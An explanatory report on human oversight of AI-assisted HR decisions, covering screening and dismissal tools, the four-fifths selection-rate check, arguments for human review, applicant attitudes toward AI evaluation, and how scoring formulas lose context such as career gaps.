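# Human oversight of AI-assisted HR decisions: the social context it must capture and how to make review effective

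## How AI is used in HR decisions and what human oversight means

Employers use artificial intelligence in human resources (HR) to find, screen, rank and interview job applicants, and to inform decisions on performance, discipline and dismissal. Some of the software filters by keyword, and some uses machine learning to derive a scoring rule from examples. Both usually produce a recommendation, meaning any output that favours one decision, such as a score, a rank, a shortlist or a pass/fail label.

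Human oversight means the arrangements by which people check, correct or stop the use of an AI system in HR decisions, from its design to individual decisions. A reviewer is the person who examines the system's output on an applicant or employee, before or after it takes effect. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation. How much a reviewer can achieve depends heavily on the stage at which they receive the case, so it helps to follow one person through the process.

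### From job advert to offer

Suppose a woman is looking for work as a warehouse dispatcher. Sourcing, the search for candidates, starts before she knows the job exists. A recruiter gives an advertising platform a target audience and a job description, perhaps drafted by generative AI. The platform combines these with data on its users to choose who sees the advert. The recruiter can rewrite the description or widen the audience, but people who never see the advert leave no file to review.

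She does see it, and applies. At the screening stage, a tool takes her CV, her answers to a form and sometimes a test result, and returns a pass or fail. Mondaq's *EEOC's Guidance On Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary of US government guidance, lists typical tools: CV scanners that favour certain keywords, chatbots that reject applicants who lack a set requirement, and tests that compute a "job fit" score from a game.

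One such game-based tool, made by the vendor pymetrics, is unusually well documented. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each new applicant between 0 and 1, and the employer saw "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as good examples, and it did this before anyone had applied.

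A proxy is a measured feature that stands in for something else. Here, gameplay is a proxy for success in the job. An unbroken work history can likewise be a proxy for reliability. Employers need proxies because nobody can observe how an applicant will perform next year.

The average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, and the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which on those averages is about 1,000 per position. Bommasani and colleagues treat these applicants as rejected, arguing that no staff could read so many files by hand. That is a reasonable inference for hiring on this scale, but the data record only the tool's recommendations, not what each employer then did. Recruiters do consider lower-ranked applicants when there are fewer applications. Earlier research that the paper cites found that they shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants whom a tool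 had ranked in the bottom half.

Ranking sorts the remaining candidates by score into a list or a set of bands. Some pymetrics clients preferred red, yellow and green bands, or five tiers. A recruiter can read the whole list or check a few files from the bottom, but with well over a thousand candidates left, most will start at the top and stop when they have enough.

Our dispatcher ranks high enough for a recorded interview. Software transcribes her video or audio and produces either a score against set criteria or a written summary. The reviewer can compare the transcript with the recording, but this takes far longer than reading the score. At the offer stage, a tool may use the earlier scores and the company's pay data to suggest a preferred candidate and a salary. A hiring manager normally signs the offer. The manager has full authority at this point but few candidates to choose from,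 because anyone the tools removed is already out of the process.

### From performance score to dismissal

Once she has the job, software can measure her work. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists tools that track completed tasks, working time, speed, location, fatigue, and the content or tone of calls and emails. Other tools it lists set targets, keep leaderboards, and reward or sanction performance. For a dispatcher, software might turn loads sent per hour and minutes logged off into a weekly rating. Before the rating counts, her line manager can correct the record, for example if the scanner was down on Tuesday, or add an explanation.

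In disciplinary cases, the software checks the ratings and absence records and alerts HR or drafts a warning when they cross a threshold. An HR officer can check the underlying records and hear the employee's account before the warning goes out. For dismissals, the software uses the accumulated ratings and warnings to recommend termination or, in a round of redundancies, to produce a list of names. A manager can still refuse. But by then the file has more entries, and they are not independent of one another. A low rating and two warnings may all come from one faulty measurement, which a reviewer could mistake for three separate pieces of evidence.

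### How many employers use such tools

Nobody has a clean figure for the share of employers that use AI in HR decisions. The official surveys measure neighbouring things.

For current employees, the broadest source is an OECD survey, published in 2025, of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%. Tools that evaluate workers were rarer outside the United States, at 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, 23% of firms had software to reward good performance and 14% had software to sanction poor performance. These figures overstate the use of AI, because the survey also counted scheduling and time-recording programs that contain none. A more relevant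 figure comes from a study for the European Commission, which found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers used to make, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews.

General business statistics count AI specifically, but they cover its use for any purpose, not just HR. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 20% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year before, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) put the share at around 35% in June 2026, and at 49% for businesses with 250 or more employees. Only a tenth of the adopters with ten or more employees described their use as extensive. The same ONS bulletin reports that 55% of employed people use AI for work or education.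 A manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot on a private account may therefore be counted in the figure for individuals but not in the one for firms.

The evidence on recruitment is thinner. Randstad (2025), a staffing company with a commercial interest in the subject, surveys German firms with the ifo Institute, an economic research body. It found that among firms using AI in recruiting, 70% used it to write job adverts and 55% to place them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier publication for the much-quoted estimate that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, but did not measure it themselves.

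In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who use these tools raised unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong, making it their most common concern.

### Who decides, and when

Automated HR recommendations can have three levels of human involvement. At the first, a person decides every case, and nothing happens to the applicant until she accepts or overrides the output. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". At the second, outputs take effect automatically, but a person monitors them and can halt or reverse them. At the third, no one is involved, as when a chatbot rejects an applicant for lacking a driving licence and sends the email itself.

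A single tool can fall under more than one of these labels. At an employer that used pymetrics, a recruiter decided on the applicants marked "recommend", but probably nobody reviewed those marked "do not recommend". Such an employer could truthfully state that a human makes every hire, even though nobody looks at a large share of the rejections. Nobody will notice when the tool rejects a suitable applicant, whereas an interviewer will often notice an unsuitable one it let through.

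The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as requiring at least one person who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. The EDPS argues that a process with such a person is still in effect automated if they accept an output mainly because a system produced it, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

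Oversight can also take place before deployment, during individual decisions, or afterwards. Before deployment, an employer can test the tool on past or trial applications, question the choice of proxies, move the cut-off, or decide not to buy it. These checks cover many people at once but cannot account for the circumstances of each future applicant. A person reviewing a single decision can consider those circumstances. The EDPS regards review at this stage, in real time, as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. But a recruiter who reads ten applications in a morning cannot tell that women are passing the screen at a much lower rate than men, which only a later audit of the pooled results will reveal.

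An appeal comes after the decision, and the affected person has to start it. To do so, she must know there is something to appeal, and people are often unaware that an automated system has assessed them. An employee who received a written warning is better placed to appeal than an applicant who never heard back.

How much human oversight an employer needs depends on the stakes. The EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention calls for oversight that fits the context and is proportionate to the risk. By that standard, an employer can use lighter checks for software that places job adverts than for software that proposes dismissals. Legal duties vary by country.

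Reviewers can trust a tool too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, the screen marks our dispatcher down for lack of experience, and the recruiter rejects her even though her CV shows six years of the same work under another job title. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a tool's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. For example, a manager sets aside a work-sample test with a good record of predicting performance because another candidate was pleasant company. Neither an override nor a low number of overrides is therefore proof of good oversight.

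### The selection-rate ratio

The most common check on a tool's pooled results is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. If an employer selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the rates are 0.30 and 0.50, and the ratio is 0.6. US practice is to divide by the rate of the most-selected group and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This is known as the "80% rule" or "four-fifths rule".

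The rule comes from 1978 guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, applies to private employers. It is a rule of thumb, and Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* reports the agency's caution that a procedure that meets it may still be unlawful. The rule's official standing is now in doubt because the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional, and on 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent a final rule withdrawing the guidelines' interpretive parts for White House review. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) says that existing obligations generally stand until the withdrawal is published and takes effect, and that claims over unequal effects rest on the statute itself.

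A ratio from a handful of people means little, so analysts add a test of statistical significance. Bommasani and colleagues divide the gap between the two rates by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce, and require a result of at least 1.96. In the example the overall selection rate is 80 out of 200, or 0.4, and the calculation is

z = (0.50 − 0.30) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.9

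which clears the bar. With 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men the ratio is still 0.6, but z falls to about 0.9, and chance could easily explain the difference.

The choice of which results to pool matters as much. Across all pymetrics positions together, the models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. These positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The paper compares this to a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still show equal rates overall. The true extent of these disparities may be larger, since about 60% of applicants had not stated their race.

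No version of the ratio measures qualifications. Suppose that only 30 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men could do the job, and the tool picked exactly those people. The ratio would be 0.6, and every decision would be right. If 50 of each could do the job and the tool made the same selections, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the tool would have rejected at least 20 capable women. A tool that picked 40 women and 40 men at random would have a ratio of 1 but make mistakes in both groups. US law separately considers whether a test with unequal effects is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Mondaq notes that the EEOC's guidance on AI did not address this question. The ratio also doesn't identify which of the 70 rejected women should have been selected, so someone has to review their files to find out.

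## Why human review is called for

The most familiar argument for human review is that a reviewer who reads the rejected files may find applicants whom the tool should have passed. This argument depends on reviewers finding them. Other arguments concern what an employer owes an individual, who is accountable for a decision, and whether the person affected gets a hearing. These arguments are worth considering separately because an objection can defeat one without defeating the others.

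### Facts the tool lacks

Suppose the dispatcher's weekly rating drops in March. The software has her loads per hour, but her line manager knows that she spent the month training two new colleagues. A better scoring formula would not help, because that fact is not in the data. Even if the software is generally the better judge of performance, the manager's review is useful because the manager sometimes knows something that settles a case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail decisions, gives the same reason for letting people override a rule: the data may contain errors, or an unusual fact may make the rule unreliable.

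Many employers believe that hiring software makes mistakes a careful reader could catch. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a survey by Fuller and colleagues in which 88% of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany agreed that qualified candidates are screened out because their CVs do not exactly match the job description. The survey measured opinion rather than counting errors, but the executives had no obvious reason to criticize their own systems.

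The best objection to human review is that reviewers may not use the extra facts they have. The bail study found that simple decision trees with only a few cues could accurately model judges' decisions, although judges can consider far more. In recruitment, the tool may even be better informed than the reviewer. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which AI assessment appeared to capture soft skills and potential that human recruiters overlooked, while the recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases. Reviewers also tend to defer to the tool. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) found that people largely followed racially biased recommendations.

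One reply to the finding about judges is that a simple model can predict most of a judge's decisions and still miss the few in which something unusual changed the outcome, which are the ones that matter here. This reply supports review only by someone who has information the tool did not use, or who can get it, such as a line manager or a recruiter who telephones the applicant. A recruiter who sees only a score and the CV behind it can offer a second opinion but no new facts. The argument for review is therefore stronger for performance ratings and dismissals, where a manager knows the employee, than for the first screening of thousands of applicants the recruiter does not know.

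### Judging the person and not only the category

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Reuben Binns (2019) discusses "individual justice", the idea that people deserve to be assessed on their own qualities and circumstances, not on generalisations about groups they belong to. This argument would hold even if the tool were highly accurate. The idea is old. Aristotle thought that some matters of human conduct cannot be settled correctly in general terms, and German lawyers call justice in the particular case *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*.

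Computer scientists use a similar phrase, "individual fairness", for the different standard that applicants who are similar in the respects that matter for the job should get similar results. Binns gives the example of an employer that adjusts its model because the model favours men. A man then misses out on an interview and points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. Individual fairness supports his complaint. Yet a model that met this standard would still not treat him as an individual in the older sense. It would judge him only by his measured features and give everyone who shared them the same result, based on how earlier people with those features turned out. He would still be judged as a member of a category, though one much smaller than "men", and more data would only make that category smaller.

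A person can also consider a reason that nobody anticipated when the system was built. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, gives the example of a teacher whose student keeps failing. The teacher asks why, learns that the student is looking after siblings at home, and extends the deadlines. The paper calls this capacity empathy and counts it among the main reasons for human oversight. Writing about the courts, Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictions drawn from whole populations are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. Participants in three experiments by Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, raised related concerns about algorithmic decisions, including arbitrariness, generalisation and loss of dignity.

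One objection is that people generalise too. An interviewer who distrusts applicants with three jobs in two years is judging them by earlier applicants, as a model does, and nobody could assess a stranger without some generalisation of this kind. This objection defeats the purest version of individual justice, but not a more modest one that allows an assessment to start from a generalisation as long as the applicant's own circumstances can change the result.

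Consistency is a harder problem. If one recruiter excuses a missing certificate after reading the cover letter and another does not, two similar applicants get different results for no good reason. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, holds that only human judgment can serve individual justice, but acknowledges that employers and agencies may apply it unevenly. A University of Oxford notice for a talk by Binns describes the danger that the privileged could get human discretion while the powerless get automated decisions. In hiring, a prospective finance director might get a long conversation while a warehouse applicant gets an online game. An employer can reduce the unevenness by having reviewers record why they made an exception and offer it to the next person with the same reason, though this does not help applicants whose files no reviewer opens.

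Newer software complicates the argument. Binns's 2019 paper describes models that accept a limited range of inputs, but a language model can read a cover letter and respond to an explanation its developers never thought of. Software might eventually provide individual justice if that requires only that someone or something takes the explanation into account, but no improvement in software will be enough if a person must do it. Readers who don't see why a person must do it will probably give this argument less weight than Binns does.

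### Someone to answer for the decision

Corrêa and colleagues base the argument for accountability on two purposes of legal liability, repairing harm and deterring it. Software cannot compensate anyone, and the prospect of a penalty does not make it more careful. An employee who loses her job on a tool's recommendation needs a person who must justify the decision and can correct it.

But liability alone does not require a reviewer, because the employer is a legal person that can pay compensation and respond to penalties whether or not anyone reviewed the decision. A reviewer can say which evidence counted in a particular decision, what the tool got wrong, and why the employee's explanation did or did not change the outcome. This is the strongest form of the argument, and it assumes that the reviewer understood the decision and could have changed it.

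Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied what happens when people are responsible for automated systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and of the people who built and managed it.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but they had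 wrong information, others had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

A recruiter can end up in a similar position. At an employer that used the pymetrics games, a recruiter could see that the model did not recommend an applicant, but could hardly tell from this whether the gameplay was relevant to the job. If the recruiter confirms the rejection and it later proves discriminatory, the file shows a human decision under the recruiter's name, with no mention of the vendor who built the model or the executive who bought it.

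Green (2021), who studies government algorithms, takes the criticism further, arguing that an oversight rule can legitimise a tool that might otherwise have been abandoned. When critics show that a tool is too unreliable for high-stakes decisions, lawmakers may allow it on condition that a person reviews its output. If reviewers cannot detect the errors, the faulty tool stays in use, the public has a false sense of security, and the vendor and the agency can both blame the front-line employee. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) reports Green's more practical point that overseers have many cases and little time.

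Defenders of oversight can reply that some review is better than none. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may rely too heavily on the system and lack time or knowledge, but still find the extra safeguard preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. This reply works if the employer will use the tool in any case. It does not address Green's main question, which is whether the promise of review leads organisations to adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. If so, a reviewed tool should be compared with no tool.

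Green's proposal would still allow human review. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that empirical evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would then review this justification and approve or reject it through a democratic process. This second stage is harder to apply to a private employer, which has no electorate, although a regulator or works council could do part of the job. The evidence requirement is easier to apply, because an employer can test whether its reviewers notice errors before relying on them.

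An employer can also answer Elish's criticism by matching responsibility to control. The executive who chose the tool is responsible for that choice, the person who set the cut-off is responsible for where it was set, and the reviewer is responsible only for what they could see in the file in the time available. Without that division, adding a reviewer can make accountability worse, because it gives everyone else someone to blame.

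### A chance to be heard

An applicant who disagrees with a rejection may want to say so to someone who can change it. She may know that the tool misread a date, or that her last employer used a different name. On one view, she also has a claim to take part in the decision and to receive an answer to what she says, because it concerns her livelihood and affects her more than anyone else involved. A more accurate tool would not remove that claim, just as strong evidence against a defendant does not remove the right to a defence.

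Huq (2020) notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that European law has embraced such a right and American law is moving towards it, but that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. It could mean that a person makes the decision from the start, or only that a person reviews it on request. Green objects that review on request puts the burden on the person harmed. Even if an applicant knows that software assessed her, she has to work out what went wrong and find time to complain, perhaps while applying for other jobs. Applicants with the most time and confidence will appeal most often, and they may not be the ones the tool treated worst.

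Employers can shift part of this burden by telling rejected applicants that a tool assessed them, giving a reason and offering a simple way to respond. An explanation does not replace the chance to respond. Binns and colleagues compared several styles of explanation and concluded that there may be no best one. The style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles side by side, which real applicants never do.

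Employers' usual objection to human review is its cost. The average pymetrics position had about 1,000 applicants whom the model did not recommend. If 5% of them asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the employer would need about 17 hours of staff time per position. That is a real expense, but much smaller than the cost of reading every file. If half of them asked, the reviews would take about 167 hours, and few employers would agree to that voluntarily.

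### If review did not improve decisions

Suppose an audit finds that a firm's reviewers reverse as many right recommendations as wrong ones. Their decisions are then no more accurate than the tool's. The possibility that reviewers know facts the tool lacks does not justify review at this firm, since whatever they know is not improving the decisions. Deterrence does not justify it either, because penalising people for errors they cannot detect will not reduce those errors.

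The other reasons for human review still apply, since the firm may owe its applicants individual consideration, an explanation from someone who understands the decision, and an answer to their objections. How far those reasons can outweigh accuracy is a matter of judgment. If review made decisions markedly worse, the firm would have to weigh the value of being heard against the harm to people its reviewers wrongly rejected, who would also have a strong complaint.

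Some reasons for human review hold even when it does not improve accuracy, but they do not justify a token review. A recruiter who spends forty seconds on a file has not considered the applicant as an individual or listened to anyone, and could not explain the decision afterwards. Reviewers need at least as much time and authority to do these things as they need to catch errors.

Reviewing for accuracy and reviewing to give people a hearing lead to different choices of cases. An employer interested only in accuracy would send reviewers to the files where the tool errs most and stop reviews where they do more harm than good. An employer that wants to give people a hearing would offer one to anybody who asks, including applicants whose rejection was almost certainly right. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* identifies a similar split in research on procedural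 justice, where two accounts of why applicants value procedure differ on whether it should matter more to them as wrongful rejections increase. A better tool makes an appeal less valuable to applicants who want it purely to correct mistakes, but not necessarily to those who want it for its own sake.

### What applicants want

Whether people apply when AI evaluates them is a more telling measure of their trust in it than their survey answers. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment on this with 1,191 people in the United Kingdom. Participants did a timed addition task, then wrote a short application about their motivation, strategy and how well they thought they had done. They decided whether to apply under each of four evaluation regimes, which differed in who scored the applications.

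Candidates who applied earned £16 if they ranked first in a group of four and nothing otherwise. Those who stayed out earned a guaranteed £4. Someone who cared only about average earnings would apply if they thought their chance of winning was above 4/16, or 25%, which is the average chance in a group of four. A small loss of confidence in the evaluator could therefore change their decision.

| Who scored the application | Men who applied | Women who applied |
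|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 33.11% | 33.39% |
| A person who had seen ChatGPT's score | 32.44% | 31.02% |
| ChatGPT, with a person's score as advice | 30.95% | 29.83% |
| ChatGPT alone | 29.95% | 28.81% |

When ChatGPT replaced the human evaluator altogether, applications fell by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Both falls were statistically significant, but the 1.4-point difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, so the overall result is weak evidence that AI deters women more than men.

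Human involvement reduced the deterrent effect, and it mattered who had the final say. Among men and women combined, applications fell by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points when ChatGPT decided with human advice. They fell by 1.5 points when a person decided with ChatGPT's advice, a drop that could be due to chance. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that requiring human involvement does not eliminate applicants' aversion to AI. When a person makes the decision, which is the arrangement closest to ordinary human review, the evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from women who had earlier preferred fixed pay per correct answer to a winner-takes-all contest. Their application rate fell from 23.4% to just under 20% when the human evaluator had ChatGPT's advice, a drop just short of statistical significance. Men who had made the same choice applied almost as often as before.

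These women underestimated the scores ChatGPT alone would give them, expecting an average of 5.86 out of 10 and receiving 6.24. What deters applicants is therefore a poor guide to what would harm them. The experiment was also very different from a real job search, because only small sums were at stake and each person saw all four regimes, which may have made the differences between the regimes more noticeable.

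In other settings applicants have welcomed AI, often because they expected prejudice from people. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, reports two field experiments on recruitment in technology, where most workers are men. Using AI in some cases more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants, partly because of how women responded to it. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Might AI boost gender diversity?* (2023), reports a smaller gender gap in completing applications and survey evidence that women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators. In studies that Irlenbusch and colleagues review, the preference for AI was also stronger among women who had experienced discrimination at work or whose human evaluator would be a man.

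Many of the job seekers interviewed for *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) likewise worried more about bias in recruiters than in AI. One could not tell whether they were being rejected for a real shortcoming or because the recruiter already had a friend of a friend in mind. However, the interviewees had just tried a prototype that gave them detailed feedback, which few employers offer with or without AI.

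The largest study, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms*, examined interviews and involved about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. These were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Jabarian told Poets&Quants for Execs, in *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, that many candidates, especially women, felt less judged by the AI, although the study found no evidence that the recruiters discriminated. Convenience may explain part of the preference, since the AI system let applicants book an interview sooner, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

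A human recruiter reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision. The 78% chose software to ask the questions, but they had no option to let it decide as well. Their choice is compatible with an earlier finding by Newman and colleagues, cited by Irlenbusch and colleagues, that combining people with AI makes a process seem fairer only if a person remains the default decision-maker.

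## What a score leaves out about a person's economic circumstances

A two-year break in a CV may mean that an applicant lost interest in working, or that her father had a stroke and the family could not afford a carer. The second explanation is an example of context, which is a fact about a person's culture, language or economic circumstances that changes what the evidence about them means. Scoring software often records the break but drops the reason for it. This happens in stages, each of which can look sensible to whoever designed it.

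### How circumstances drop out

Information about a person's economic circumstances can be lost as early as the application form. A form with boxes for employer, job title, start date and end date has no place for unpaid care, shifts in a cousin's shop or a summer of cash-in-hand building work. Someone who spent two years nursing a parent can submit the same record as someone who spent two years travelling, and nothing later in the process will distinguish them unless a person asks.

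Software then converts the answers into features, which are quantities a formula can use. A blank between two jobs might become "24 months without work", and a university's name might become its rank. Designers choose which features to extract, and their choice can protect applicants as well as harm them. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025), in *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, studied a matching tool at a recruitment company by interviewing two recruiters and a developer. The tool takes job titles from a CV but not employment dates or the names of employers and schools. It therefore cannot lower anyone's score for a career gap, but it also cannot distinguish ten years in a job from ten weeks.

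A tool that learns from examples also needs past outcomes to learn from, and employers have performance records only for people they hired. Pymetrics, for example, used the gameplay of current employees as its model of success. If a firm has rarely hired anyone after a career break, nearly all its good performers will have unbroken work histories. The software may treat an unbroken history as a sign of quality when it only reflects whom the firm used to hire. The choice of outcome can also hide people's circumstances. If the outcome is staying for a year, the tool would count an employee who left because the night bus stopped running and one who left because they hated the work as the same kind of failure.

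Next, a formula combines the features. The tool that Brännström and colleagues studied adds its sub-scores using fixed weights, then adjusts the total for the candidate's distance from the employer. If a long distance multiplied the total by 0.9 (an invented figure), a score of 80 would become 72. The formula doesn't account for why someone lives far away, what rent costs near the workplace or whether the candidate would move. The researchers recommended removing the distance rule, adapting it to each vacancy or testing its effects. They had no data on outcomes, so they could identify how the rule could exclude people unfairly but not how often it does.

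Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no visible formula of this kind but can behave as if they did. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to score 172,800 invented pairings of freelancers and projects. A weighted sum of the profiles' attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. In such a sum, points gained on one attribute cancel points lost on another, whatever caused the loss.

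Finally, a cut-off turns the total into a yes or a no. In the Brännström study, the tool gave the recruiter its top candidates as a ranked list without scores, so the recruiter could not see whether the candidates were close or far apart. The recruiters also did not know that the tool discarded their job description whenever the client had supplied one. In those cases, adding "career returners welcome" to the recruiter's description would not have changed the ranking.

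### Two candidates and one cut-off

Suppose an employer scores applicants for a payroll job out of 100. Skills count for 50 points, continuous employment for 30 and the prestige of the applicant's school for 20. The cut-off is 75. Candidate B spent two years caring for a parent.

| Component | Maximum | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 50 | 40 | 46 |
| Continuous employment | 30 | 28 | 14 |
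| School prestige | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 68 |

The employer interviews A and rejects B, who has the stronger skills.

A reviewer who sees only B's total can confirm little more than that 68 is less than 75. Another applicant, C, might also total 68, with 24 points for skills, 28 for continuous employment and 16 for school prestige. The reviewer could not tell from the totals that B is the best payroll clerk of the three and C is by far the worst.

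B lost 4 points on skills, 16 on continuous employment and 12 on school prestige. The formula is flawed, because even full marks for skills would have given B only 50 + 14 + 8 = 72, too low for an interview. The career break kept B from an interview only because B's school also scored low. With A's 16 points for prestige and the same two years away, B would have scored 76 and passed. An applicant whose parents had paid for a better-known school could therefore have taken the same break and still got an interview.

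The components don't show the reason for the break. Fourteen points out of 30 could equally reflect illness, redundancy, prison or care, so the reviewer has to get the reason from the candidate or the file. The reviewer must then decide what the employer meant the 30 points to measure. If they were a proxy for reliability, two years of caring for a parent is no evidence against B. The break could also mean that B's knowledge is out of date, but the skills component covers that directly, and B did well on it.

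One way to correct the score is to drop the continuity component and calculate each total as a percentage of the remaining 70 points. B then has 54 out of 70, or 77%, and A has 56 out of 70, or 80%. Both clear a cut-off of 75%, so B gets an interview and A, still slightly ahead, keeps theirs.

Brännström and colleagues recommend giving recruiters the sub-scores alongside the ranking, so they can spot errors and compare the reasons for the ranking with their own. The example illustrates why this could help, but the study did not test whether sub-scores improve recruiters' decisions.

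### Career gaps and caring duties

Employers were automatically rejecting applicants for career gaps before the current generation of AI. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed more than 2,250 executives in early 2020. Among employers whose recruitment software ranked or filtered applicants for middle-skills jobs, which usually require training but not a four-year degree, 48% filtered out people with an employment gap of more than six months. The study points out that such a filter cannot identify the cause of a gap. It removes people who had a difficult pregnancy, nursed a sick spouse or moved because the army posted their partner elsewhere.

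Employers told the researchers that people with more recent experience tend to have better skills. That may be true on average, but an employment gap is then only a proxy for skills, which an employer can often measure directly, as in B's case. Among executives, 88% believed that their systems screened out qualified people for high-skills jobs, and 94% believed this for middle-skills jobs. In the study's separate survey of workers, long-term unemployed people had applied for an average of 44.2 jobs in five years and received an average of 1.2 full-time offers. Those figures show how poor their chances were, but not how much software contributed.

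Language models can penalise an employment gap without an explicit rule. In 2023, NYU Tandon's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* reported research suggesting that maternity gaps could lead models to screen out qualified candidates. In *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening*, Moone (2026) describes a later experiment in which graduate students in Illinois tested five versions of a résumé for each of 20 job descriptions. The model clearly marked down résumés with an unexplained gap of one or two years. The experiment was small and used one screening set-up. It tested only unexplained gaps, so it does not show whether a line such as "full-time carer for my father" would have removed the penalty.

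A model can rate candidates with career gaps favourably in general and still give a lower score to a particular CV with a gap. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, in twelve languages, whether candidates with an employment gap perform as well as those without one. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour candidates with gaps, the averages ranged from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2, but the experiment did not test how the models score CVs. Guey and colleagues know of no published study establishing whether people with gaps perform equally well once hired. An employer that deducts points for gaps therefore needs evidence from its own workforce, and so does a vendor that promises gaps make no difference to performance.

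### Schools, foreign degrees and internships

In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) measured the effect of a university's name by giving four smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the same credentials and changing only the name. Across hiring and four other kinds of decision, candidates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) averaged 7.76 out of 10, and otherwise identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador averaged 7.46.

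That comparison mixes a university's prestige with its location, so the researchers ran another experiment that added a highly ranked Mexican university and an unranked American one. In the hiring scenarios, which were for research scientists, a prestigious university added 0.16 points and a university in a rich country added 0.19. A foreign degree can therefore put an applicant at a disadvantage that the university's ranking doesn't explain. But each country group had only two universities, so the 0.19 may partly reflect those particular institutions.

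On a 100-point scale, the gap between MIT and Guayaquil would be 3 points, much less than the 8 points that separated A from B on prestige in the invented example. A difference that small matters only to applicants near the cut-off, but when thousands apply, many are near it.

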